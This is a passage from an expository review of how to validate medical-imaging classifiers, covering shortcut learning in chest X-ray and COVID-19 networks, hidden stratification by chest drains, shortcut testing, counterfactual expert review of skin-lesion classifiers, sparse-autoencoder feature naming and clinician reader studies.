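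The group then compares discrimination and calibration between hospitals. Discrimination, which the AUC measures, is how well the network ranks diseased patients above healthy ones. Calibration is how well its predicted probabilities match how often patients have the disease. If it gives 100 patients a 20% probability of disease, about 20 of them should have it.

A network can still rank patients well at a new hospital but become useless at its old threshold. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On the eight findings they could compare at Stanford, the average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But with the threshold chosen at NIH, the share of pulmonary oedema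 cases the network detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. It still ranked patients with oedema above those without it fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, but almost all the oedema patients' scores were below the threshold. A failure like this calls for a new threshold, but not necessarily a new network. A large fall in AUC is more worrying for clinical relevance, because the ranking itself has got worse.

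In Hanoi, the average AUC on ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893. Five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. The rise may therefore reflect cleaner labels rather than better evidence found by the network.

Chapagai and colleagues also checked whether attribution maps could warn of errors at a new hospital. For each map, they divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. For the findings that the convolutional network reported, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the network was right or wrong. Adding this ratio to an error detector based on the network's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. The whole chest is a crude target, but maps that stay on it from one hospital to the next show very little about whether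 the diagnoses are correct.

### COVID-19 networks that had learned the source of the X-ray

In 2020, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had often taken the X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

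The researchers assembled two datasets. They built the first in the usual way and intended the second to be fairer, because all its X-rays came from one region of Spain.

| Dataset | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 408, taken from scientific publications and websites | 112,120 from one US hospital |
| II | 1,596 from several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia |

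Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.76. The networks therefore lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

The researchers examined two other possible causes of the drop. Simpler networks had an equally large drop, so the complexity of the original networks did not explain it. The datasets might also have defined the disease differently. Published images tend to show obvious cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include infected people with normal-looking lungs. The drop remained when the researchers relabelled the Spanish X-rays, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

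They made attribution maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They then trained a generative model to make uninfected patients' X-rays look like infected patients' and vice versa. The model changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of infection, but it often changed the side markers and image borders too.

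To confirm the suspicion, they swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-ray. In the example they show, the uninfected patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%, while the infected patient's fell only from above 99.9% to 98.8%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the infected patient's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the uninfected patient's score more. In another uninfected patient's X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in infected patients' images, raised the probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%. Both cues had a strong effect, but two of these three diagnoses would have stayed the same, so neither fully determined the output.

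The maps were useful here for finding possible shortcuts, but showing how much of the accuracy came from them required a second dataset, not just retraining on the first.

DeGrave and colleagues had rebuilt the networks instead of testing the originals, but *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) supports their conclusion with tests of three named, published COVID-19 networks. All three had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a popular open collection, but could not separate the classes on X-rays from a real hospital.

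A network with a lower AUC can be better evidence of a genuine sign if its AUC stays stable on outside data. The network in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) had an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its own hospital system and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested the same three collections with networks built to detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. Neither sharpness nor contrast predicted the diagnosis in any of the three, although both did in COVIDx. This rules out those two properties as explanations for the stable AUC, but other shortcuts remain possible.

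Better data collection can prevent the worst of these problems. Two researchers from the COVID-19 audit recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Physics World).

### The chest drain

If the new hospital has the same shortcut, a network that uses it can pass external validation. The group should therefore also divide the patients by whether the shortcut is present.

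Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, then labelled the drains in the test set. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal while a treated one is usually harmless.

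A simple formula explains how a good overall AUC can hide such a failure. Let $w$ be the share of pneumothorax patients who have a drain. If the group compares all the pneumothorax patients with the same set of people who don't have the condition, then

$$\text{AUC}=w\,\text{AUC}_{\text{drain}}+(1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{no drain}}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a network has an AUC of 0.96 for patients with a drain and 0.60 for patients without one. The overall AUC then depends on where the group tests it:

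| Test site | Pneumothorax patients with a drain | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 90% | 0.92 |
| Hospital that X-rays half its patients before treatment | 50% | 0.78 |
| Emergency department | 0% | 0.60 |

The network is the same in every row. If the group chose an outside hospital where 90% of patients also had a drain, external validation would reproduce the 0.92. The test also needs enough untreated patients. With 10 of them and 900 people without pneumothorax, the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.8, which is too wide to be much use.

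The formula gives an overall AUC of 0.91, but the published figure is 0.87, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues probably did not use exactly the same comparison group for all three AUCs. This doesn't change the conclusion, because the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is large.

Newer networks have the same weakness. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested large pretrained networks on small pneumothoraces. Most did well when the patient had a chest tube. When there was no tube, none did better than guessing if only a final classifier was trained on top of the frozen network, but fine-tuning the whole network improved the results. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), a chest tube also raised a model's confidence that patients had a pneumothorax when they didn't, although the confidence stayed below 0.25.

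### Dividing patients when nobody recorded the shortcut

Few X-ray collections record which patients have a drain. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) used public annotations that cover only X-rays with a pneumothorax, so its researchers trained another network to find drains in the rest. Such detectors vary in quality. The one in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set and had an overall accuracy of 97.1%. The one in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and the researchers kept only the X-rays that the detector scored very high or very low.

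Random errors by the detector mix the two groups, so the gap between them looks smaller than it is. Discarding the uncertain X-rays reduces this problem, but it may also remove the patients whose drains are hardest to see and in whom the shortcut has the least effect.

If nobody suspects a particular shortcut, the group can look for clusters of similar images on which the model makes many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features. Only 17% of the cases in the cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. Anyone comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the drains. The same method did not clearly separate the difficult cases in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, so failing to find a suspicious cluster is only weak evidence that the model uses no shortcut.

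Grouping patients by commonly recorded attributes, such as sex, is easier but can miss the cause of a failure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this approach can't detect failures due to unrecorded image properties. It can also suggest the wrong cause. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a network that detected pneumothorax performed significantly differently in men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for chest drains. They attribute a large part of the gap to the drains. A group that compared only the sexes might have looked for a problem in how the network handled male and female anatomy.

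### Shortcut testing

Every patient has an age, so a group can't compare patients with and without one. Age can also be a legitimate clue, since many diseases become more common with it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, developed a method for such attributes. It varies how much a network knows about a patient's age and measures whether the errors become more or less evenly spread across ages. For fluid around the lungs, it works as follows:

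1. Give the diagnostic network a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features.
2. Multiply the weight updates from this second output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network store more information about age, and a negative one removes it. The researchers used 25 factors with five seeds each, which gave 125 networks.
3. Freeze each network and train a simple model to predict age from its features. The average error in years shows how much information about age remains.
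4. Measure how strongly the network's rates of correct and false alarms depend on age.
5. Correlate the results of steps 3 and 4 across all networks with an AUC of at least 0.8.

For step 4, the researchers fitted two logistic curves, one for the share of diseased patients whom the network detects at each age and one for the share of healthy patients whom it wrongly flags. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the slopes per year of age, the unfairness score is

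$$s=\frac{|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|}{2}$$

A score of 0 means no steady trend with age. With a score of $s$, the rates change by a factor of roughly $e^{10s}$ over a decade, so a score of 0.02 means an increase of about 22%.

The researchers also removed some patients from the data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and disease. A negative correlation in the table means that networks with less information about age were fairer, which indicates a shortcut.

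| Data | Average age gap, with and without fluid | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Link removed | About 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The method found the shortcut where the researchers had strengthened it and not where they had removed it. Checking only whether a network encodes a patient's age would not have worked. Among networks from which a simple model could predict age to within about nine years, the average disparity was 1.6% per decade after training on the balanced data and 47% after training on the biased data.

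Brown and colleagues present acne as a case of unfairness without a shortcut. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions, and the network's performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age, but the correlation was not significant (−0.18, p = 0.07). However, the original chest X-rays, which they counted as a case of a shortcut, gave a similar correlation of −0.22. The two correlations are too close to support opposite conclusions, so it would be safer to call the acne result inconclusive.

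Shortcut testing is also narrower than a test of clinical relevance. It detects only shortcuts that make a network unfair, so it would miss one that harmed patients of all ages equally. The researchers acknowledge that it also doesn't measure how much a shortcut matters. Its advantage is that it doesn't require data from a second hospital.

### Do remedies for shortcuts hold up?

If a network fails on patients without the shortcut, the group can retrain it with a method designed to prevent shortcut learning. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several such methods. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays selected so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases. They tested them on the ordinary test set and on a version that reversed the link between sex and diagnosis.

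The simplest remedy, rebalancing, trains the network more often on the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis. Adversarial training penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the patient's sex from the network's features. The other methods reserve some features for the diagnosis and others for sex, and penalise any statistical dependence between the two sets, measured as distance correlation or mutual information.

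| Method | AUC, ordinary test set | AUC, link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with a method that separates the features. On the X-rays, though, adding distance correlation to rebalancing gained only 0.01, far less than the variation between training runs. The combination helped more on retinal scans with an artificial imaging artefact, where it raised the AUC on the reversed test set from 0.90 to 0.98. A group that has labels for a known shortcut should probably try rebalancing first, since it is simple and produced most of the improvement on real X-rays.

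All the test X-rays in this comparison came from the same source as the training X-rays, so although the results show that the remedies reduce reliance on sex, they don't show that the retrained networks would work at another hospital. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* does include tests on images from outside the training distribution. In its method, a "teacher" network first learns from a small, carefully chosen set of images without the shortcut. A "student" network then learns from the large biased dataset, with a penalty at each layer for departing from the teacher's predictions. In many cases, the student did about as well as a network trained entirely on unbiased data, even on images from outside the training distribution.

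That is the right comparison because almost any network may lose some accuracy at a new hospital, and the unbiased network shows how much of the loss is unrelated to the shortcut. But the experiments used shortcuts the researchers already knew about. There is less evidence that these remedies help against a shortcut nobody has identified, which is when a group most needs external validation.

### Shared shortcuts and different patients

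Good results at another hospital don't rule out a shortcut, because hospitals have a lot in common. DeGrave and colleagues trained separate networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray, and these still had AUCs of about 0.95 or more when tested on the other dataset. A COVID-19 network could therefore use either cue at both hospitals if that cue was linked to infection at both.

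The researchers conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is plausible, since about half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset and shared cues probably explain some of the rest. But they did not measure how much the shared cues contributed, so their conclusion is an inference.

Poor results don't prove that a network uses a shortcut either. A network trained mostly on severe cases may have learned a genuine sign that is faint in mild ones, and its AUC will fall at a clinic that sees patients earlier in their disease. The group can reduce this problem by comparing patients with similar conditions at both hospitals. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for demographic groups by sampling the same combinations of findings and labels from each, so that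 a difference in case mix isn't mistaken for a difference in the model's behavior.

Training a second network at the new hospital would also help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the original network's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.75. If a network trained on enough local patients also reaches only about 0.75, the cases there are probably harder or the labels less reliable. If the local network reaches 0.90, the images contain evidence that the original network either didn't use or used in a way that doesn't transfer. But the local network may have learned its own shortcut, so the group should test it on patients without the suspected shortcut before using it as the standard.

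## Having clinicians identify and judge the learned features

A network can pass an external test without anyone knowing what it detects. Two networks that highlight the same mole may be responding to different features, such as its pigment and its redness. To find out what each network uses, a clinician who knows skin disease has to see which changes to the image alter the output and name them.

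Counterfactual images allow clinicians to identify and judge the features a network has learned. A generative model alters images in ways that change the network's output, and clinicians then work out what changed. The researchers don't need to suspect a particular feature in advance.

### A protocol for expert review

1. From each of about 100 real images, make two edited copies, one that the network classifies as diseased and one that it classifies as healthy.
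2. Discard pairs that fail to change the diagnosis or have obvious defects, and record how many remain.
3. Shuffle the pairs, and hide the network's output and which copy is which.
4. Have at least two clinicians, working separately, describe every difference in their own words.
5. Group descriptions that mean the same thing into a list. The clinicians use the list for the remaining pairs but can still add to it.
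6. Measure how well the clinicians agree.
7. Have them classify each feature as a recognised sign, a plausible new sign or an artefact, and predict which diagnosis it favours. Only then reveal the network's output.
8. Test the features on real images.

Comparing two edited copies is safer than comparing an edited copy with the original, because any marks the generative model leaves should appear in both edited copies. Free descriptions matter in step 4 because a fixed list would contain only features the group had already thought of.

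Two kinds of control pair would make the results easier to interpret. Pairs from a network with a planted shortcut show whether the clinicians can find a shortcut. Pairs in which the edits leave the diagnosis unchanged show how often clinicians report differences that don't matter. A group comparing a centrally trained network with a federated one should shuffle both networks' pairs together, so that the clinicians can't apply different standards to them.

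For step 6, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which two clinicians agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each clinician reports a change in hair in 5 of 100 pairs, but both report it in only 2, they agree on 94 pairs. They would agree on about 90 by chance, so kappa is only 0.37.

Clinicians can disagree about a feature even when it is meaningful. In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, four pathologists labelled real tissue images and images generated to show what a network had learned. Their labels for the generated images varied more when the cancers looked alike. Researchers should therefore also measure how well their clinicians agree on real images of the same disease.

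Step 8 needs two tests. Changing only the named feature in real images shows whether the network relies on it. Measuring the feature in unedited images with known diagnoses from another hospital shows whether it is associated with the disease there. The second test is needed because the network could rely on a lighting artefact that has no association with the disease at the other hospital.

### Two dermatologists and five skin-lesion classifiers

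The protocol largely follows an audit led by Alex DeGrave, who also led the study of COVID-19 networks. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it. Two were smartphone apps already available to the public. For each classifier, the researchers trained one generative model on ordinary photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

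Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, first rejected images with visible defects. They then reviewed 960 pairs across the five classifiers, made from 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the whole review would have taken each of them roughly 24 hours. They used free text for the first 100 pairs and a shared list after that.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Standing in dermatology |
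|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except in ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Recognised sign |
| Atypical pigment network | Towards melanoma in three classifiers, on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varied between classifiers | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
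| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma on photographs | Not an established sign |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Varied between classifiers | Probably lighting or colour balance |

The classifiers had learned both real signs and probable artefacts. The dermatologists noted darker pigment in most pairs, and it was the most common difference for every classifier. But they also saw a pinker background in up to 42% of one classifier's dermoscopic pairs.

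To check the finding about pinkness, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 real dermoscopic images. A pinker tint made DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, more likely to classify a lesion as benign, but made Scanoma, one of the apps, more likely to classify it as malignant. Across all the colour shifts, the largest change in any classifier's output was a fall of 0.17, in DeepDerm.

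This result bears directly on agreement between maps. DeepDerm and Scanoma could highlight the same skin while using its colour in opposite ways.

Colour was the only feature that the researchers tested this way, because they had no reliable way to add a feature such as a pigment network without changing something else. The evidence for the other features comes from the generated images alone. DeGrave (2024) is more cautious about these features in a later version of the audit, part of the doctoral thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*. The earlier text has the classifiers "depend on" various other features of the lesion, but DeGrave writes in the thesis that the analysis "suggested" this.

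The reported frequencies also do not measure how much each feature affects the model's output, since a subtle change can have a large effect and still escape notice. They average the two dermatologists' answers, so a feature that one reported in every pair and the other never reported would score 50%, the same as one that both reported in half the pairs. This is less of a concern for the main findings because, according to the thesis, differences between the dermatologists rarely led to conflicting conclusions about a feature's presence or direction.

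A bigger concern is how the photographs were selected. Only 92 of the 889 in the collection entered the review, because a photograph's edited copies had to pass the checks for all five classifiers. Different features may matter in the other photographs.

Clinicians can also describe a change correctly without knowing its cause. In photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it always pushed the classifier's prediction towards melanoma. The effect was most prominent in a classifier trained only on light skin. The darker skin could reflect the patient's skin tone, the lighting or the camera settings, and the generative model may mix these together. DeGrave and colleagues rightly treat all three as concerning, but the remedy depends on which one is responsible.

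Before describing the differences, the dermatologists also chose the image in each pair that looked more like melanoma. Scanoma's outputs matched their choices best, although other classifiers were more accurate. Agreement with clinicians on edited images is therefore a poor substitute for testing a network's accuracy.

### A panel that also asked why the feature was useful

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues used StylEx, a generative model that changes one visual attribute at a time. This gives reviewers an easier task than DeGrave's pairs, which can differ in several ways at once. The software varied each attribute in many images and selected the attributes that most often moved the network's prediction by more than 0.15.

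The researchers applied this to eight prediction tasks on photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. A panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and clinicians then discussed each attribute. An ophthalmologist covered the eye photographs and a cardiothoracic radiologist the X-rays. The table gives some of the results for photographs of the outer eye. High blood sugar means high HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months.

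| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Recognised sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Less prominent blood vessels on the eye's surface | Recognised sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Confounder: low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age |
| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margins | Possible new sign, perhaps of disease in the eyelid's oil glands |
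| High blood sugar | A thinner pale ring around the cornea | Effect of which patients were in the dataset |

In the eyeliner example, an attribution map would highlight the edge of the eyelid, which sounds medically reasonable, and only the edited image shows that the network is responding to make-up. For the X-rays, exposure affected the network's prediction that an image was abnormal. The panel knew that staff often use portable machines for sicker patients, and suspected that the network was detecting X-rays taken with those machines.

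The design is weaker than DeGrave's in that it used one specialist for each image type and a group discussion, so nobody could measure whether two specialists would independently give the same interpretation. Lang and colleagues present the panel's interpretations as hypotheses, which is the best way to read them.

### Naming features inside the network

Newer studies try to name a network's internal features directly. Most use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts those features into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one image. Each number tends to correspond to a single visual pattern, which makes it easier to name.

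*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) applied this to prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by how the glands are arranged. The autoencoder had 2,048 features, with about 48 active at any point in the tissue. The study linked 69 of the features to six recognised gland arrangements, using 812 tissue samples that three pathologists had each outlined.

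They then set the named features to zero and reran the grading network. Its predictions of the matching cancer pattern fell by 49% to 98%. Each removal had more effect than any of 20 random removals of the same size and activity. This is unusually good evidence because it tests whether the network relies on features described in terms that pathologists use.

But the other 1,979 features have no names. Where the predictions fell by only 49%, the network had other evidence to use for the remaining half. The training also pushed the features towards the pathologists' six categories, so the method is good at confirming known signs but poor at discovering new signs or artefacts.

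Zafeiriou and colleagues also point out that sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds can find different features. They compared the maps for the named arrangements across several runs, some of which used independently trained autoencoders, and five of the six maps stayed accurate. In this case, the names were evidently more stable than the individual features behind them.

*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz et al., 2026) combines a sparse autoencoder with counterfactual images of whole tissue slides. The method picks a feature associated with the target diagnosis and strengthens it in the tissue that the classifier weights most heavily. In a blinded review by six pathologists, SCALE's images had a 91.7% win rate against other methods for plausibility and scored 96.7% for consistency with the target diagnosis.

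These figures show that the edits look like the intended disease. They provide less evidence about the classifier, because the method chooses features already associated with that disease. A classifier that also relied on differences in staining between hospitals could pass the same review.

Clinicians can also check a feature's name by using it to predict when the feature will be active. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) did this with passages of medical text instead of images. Five medical experts read a feature's description and judged whether a passage would activate it. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so typical features would probably do worse. The test would work equally well with images, and it would catch names that sound convincing but fit the feature badly.

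Some studies use other AI models to name features. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, named chest X-ray features with MedGemma, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) checks its descriptions by ranking the right one against four wrong ones. Using AI models makes it practical to name thousands of features. But even if a name like "dark image border" describes a feature perfectly, someone still has to decide whether the feature has anything to do with the disease.

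A concept bottleneck network first predicts concepts that clinicians have chosen, such as whether a structure is visible, and then bases its diagnosis on them, so clinicians don't have to name its features after training. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of clinician studies, describes such a network for ultrasound in pregnancy. The 46 clinicians in one study found its outlines of the relevant structures useful in 72.4% of cases, which is a weaker finding than showing that the outlines faithfully reflect how the network reached its diagnosis.

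### Must a useful feature already be known to medicine?

The argument for accepting only recognised signs is that other doctors have already tested them on other patients. If a network detects lens spokes, the group can rely on a long clinical record linking them to cataracts. An unfamiliar feature has no such record, and in the COVID-19 networks the unfamiliar features were letters and image borders.

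Networks can do things that clinicians can't, which is an argument against requiring every learned feature to already have a name. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which is difficult even for ophthalmologists. DeGrave's thesis describes a follow-up study that tried to explain this with hand-designed features and accounted for only part of the networks' performance. The requirement would rule out whatever explains the rest, even if some of it is real biology.

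Clinicians' vocabulary also limits the review. Lang and colleagues found attributes that visibly changed the image but that their experts could not describe. Such a feature might be an artefact or a clinical sign that nobody has needed to name.

The main danger in accepting unfamiliar features is that experts can explain almost anything after the fact. For chest X-rays, for example, Lang and colleagues report in their results section that *over*exposed, darker images made the network more likely to predict an abnormality, but in their abstract that *under*exposed ones did. The panel's explanation was that portable X-rays of sicker patients vary more in exposure. There is little reason to believe this explanation, because it fits both versions equally well.

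Two other attributes had the opposite effect of what the panel would have expected. The pale ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, yet a thicker ring made the network *less* likely to predict high blood sugar. The panel suggested that the sickest patients had left the screening programme that supplied the photographs, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. A higher collarbone on an X-ray indicates that it was taken at the bedside, and Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates, so a higher collarbone should have made the network more likely to predict that a patient was Black. It made that prediction less likely, and the panel suggested that the unusual mix of patients in the data was the reason.

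Both explanations may be right, and the group can check them against patient records, but they came after the result. If experts can find an explanation for 90% of real signs and 80% of artefacts, finding one barely changes the odds that a feature is real. The protocol therefore asks clinicians to predict a feature's direction before they see it. One correct prediction could be luck, but several would be hard to achieve by inventing explanations.

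To follow up on the pale eyelid margins as a possible new sign, a group could measure the paleness in photographs from another clinic. It could then check whether paleness still goes with high blood sugar among people of the same age, sex and skin tone, photographed in the same light. If gland disease explains the link, the link should be much weaker among people with healthy glands. Lang and colleagues warn against using the feature alone for screening.

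A sign that clinicians recognise isn't necessarily clinically relevant to the model's prediction either, because a network can use it wrongly. ModelDerm treated darker pigment in dermoscopic images as evidence against melanoma, whereas dermatologists treat it as evidence for melanoma. Clinicians' familiarity with a feature is therefore best treated as prior evidence of its relevance. A new feature can also be clinically relevant, but the researchers who report it have to supply evidence from other patients, which the literature already provides for a known feature.

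### Can clinicians spot a bad model from its maps?

Some researchers hope that clinicians will notice when a model uses the wrong evidence and ignore its advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a study published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians from 13 US states read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

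Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

The participants were diagnosing patients rather than auditing software, and each saw only a handful of predictions, so the study doesn't show that clinicians can never recognise a bad model. But clinicians would normally encounter explanations under similar conditions at work.

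Later evidence supports the same conclusion, although much of it is weak. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. The median study had 10 clinicians, and they rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured understanding, 25 reported that explanations helped. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept a wrong prediction. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

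In one of the two studies that found harm, the researchers chose cases that the model got wrong, and clinicians followed it in 86% of them. In the other, 28 clinicians made less accurate breast cancer diagnoses as the explanations became more detailed. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to encourage doubt, for example by presenting arguments for competing diagnoses. Ordinary heatmaps don't do this, so they may not have the same benefit.

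Even when the model is good, an attribution map may add little to its prediction. In another of the reviewed studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain MRI scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and attribution maps. The increase from adding maps was not statistically significant. Clinicians' confidence in their own understanding is also unreliable. When 27 ophthalmologists worked with six kinds of explanation, they often misjudged what they had understood.

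Surgeons have also rated saliency maps poorly compared with other displays. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about a system that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. They rated five kinds of explanation, then ranked them together with the plain outlines.

| Explanation | Mean satisfaction score |
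|---|---|
| Map of the model's certainty | 4.18 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 |
| Similarity of the scene to the training images | 3.80 |
| Similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The saliency map did not rank significantly higher than no explanation (p = 0.071). One surgeon objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident". The complaint is sensible, because a surgeon needs to know during an operation which boundary to distrust.

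However, the survey measured surgeons' preferences, not their ability to detect a faulty model. All 47 surgeons saw the same still image, and the researchers had drawn the displays by hand to illustrate each idea. Some surgeons complained that the saliency map favoured obvious structures over the dangerous areas between them, but they were criticising an illustration rather than a real network's output. A score of 3.62 is also fairly favourable if the scale runs from 1 to 5. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have felt satisfied with an explanation they had misunderstood.

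Clinicians have an easier task in an expert review than in these reader studies. The dermatologists in DeGrave's audit described differences in hundreds of counterfactual pairs, and the researchers looked for patterns across all of them. No dermatologist had to decide from one map whether to trust a classifier. This approach should make a consistent shortcut easier to notice, but the advantage still needs a direct test. A group could train some networks with a planted shortcut and some without, randomly assign clinicians to review either attribution maps or counterfactual pairs, and count how often they reject each kind of network. Rejections of sound networks need to be counted because a reviewer who distrusted every network would catch all the bad ones.

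## What to report and what regulators ask for

A group can run all of these tests well and still overstate the results. To avoid this, it should state in each conclusion what it tested, on which patients and with which attribution method.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Suppose a group trains one network centrally and another with federated learning to detect heart failure on chest X-rays from hospital A. An enlarged heart is a recognised sign of heart failure, and a pacemaker is a possible shortcut. The table lists the strongest claim each result would support.

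| Result | Strongest supported sentence |
|---|---|
| Similar maps from one network per regime | "The Grad-CAM maps of these two networks were similar on these X-rays." |
| Similar maps over several seeds and two attribution methods, well above the score for different patients' maps | "Under both methods, central and federated networks had similar maps for the same patient." |
| Maps that also pass deletion tests and overlap with experts' outlines of the heart | "The area around the heart influences the networks' output." |
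| Similar maps and accuracy after training on data in which pacemakers don't predict heart failure | "The network did not need pacemakers to reach this accuracy." |
| A lower predicted probability after shrinking the heart, but not after control edits | "The network relies on heart size in patients from hospital A." |
| The same effect of edits at hospitals B and C, where heart size also predicts heart failure and the network works in patients without pacemakers | "The network relies on heart size, a sign of heart failure, in patients from hospitals A, B and C." |
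| More accurate diagnoses in a reader study | "Clinicians diagnosed heart failure more accurately with the network's help." |

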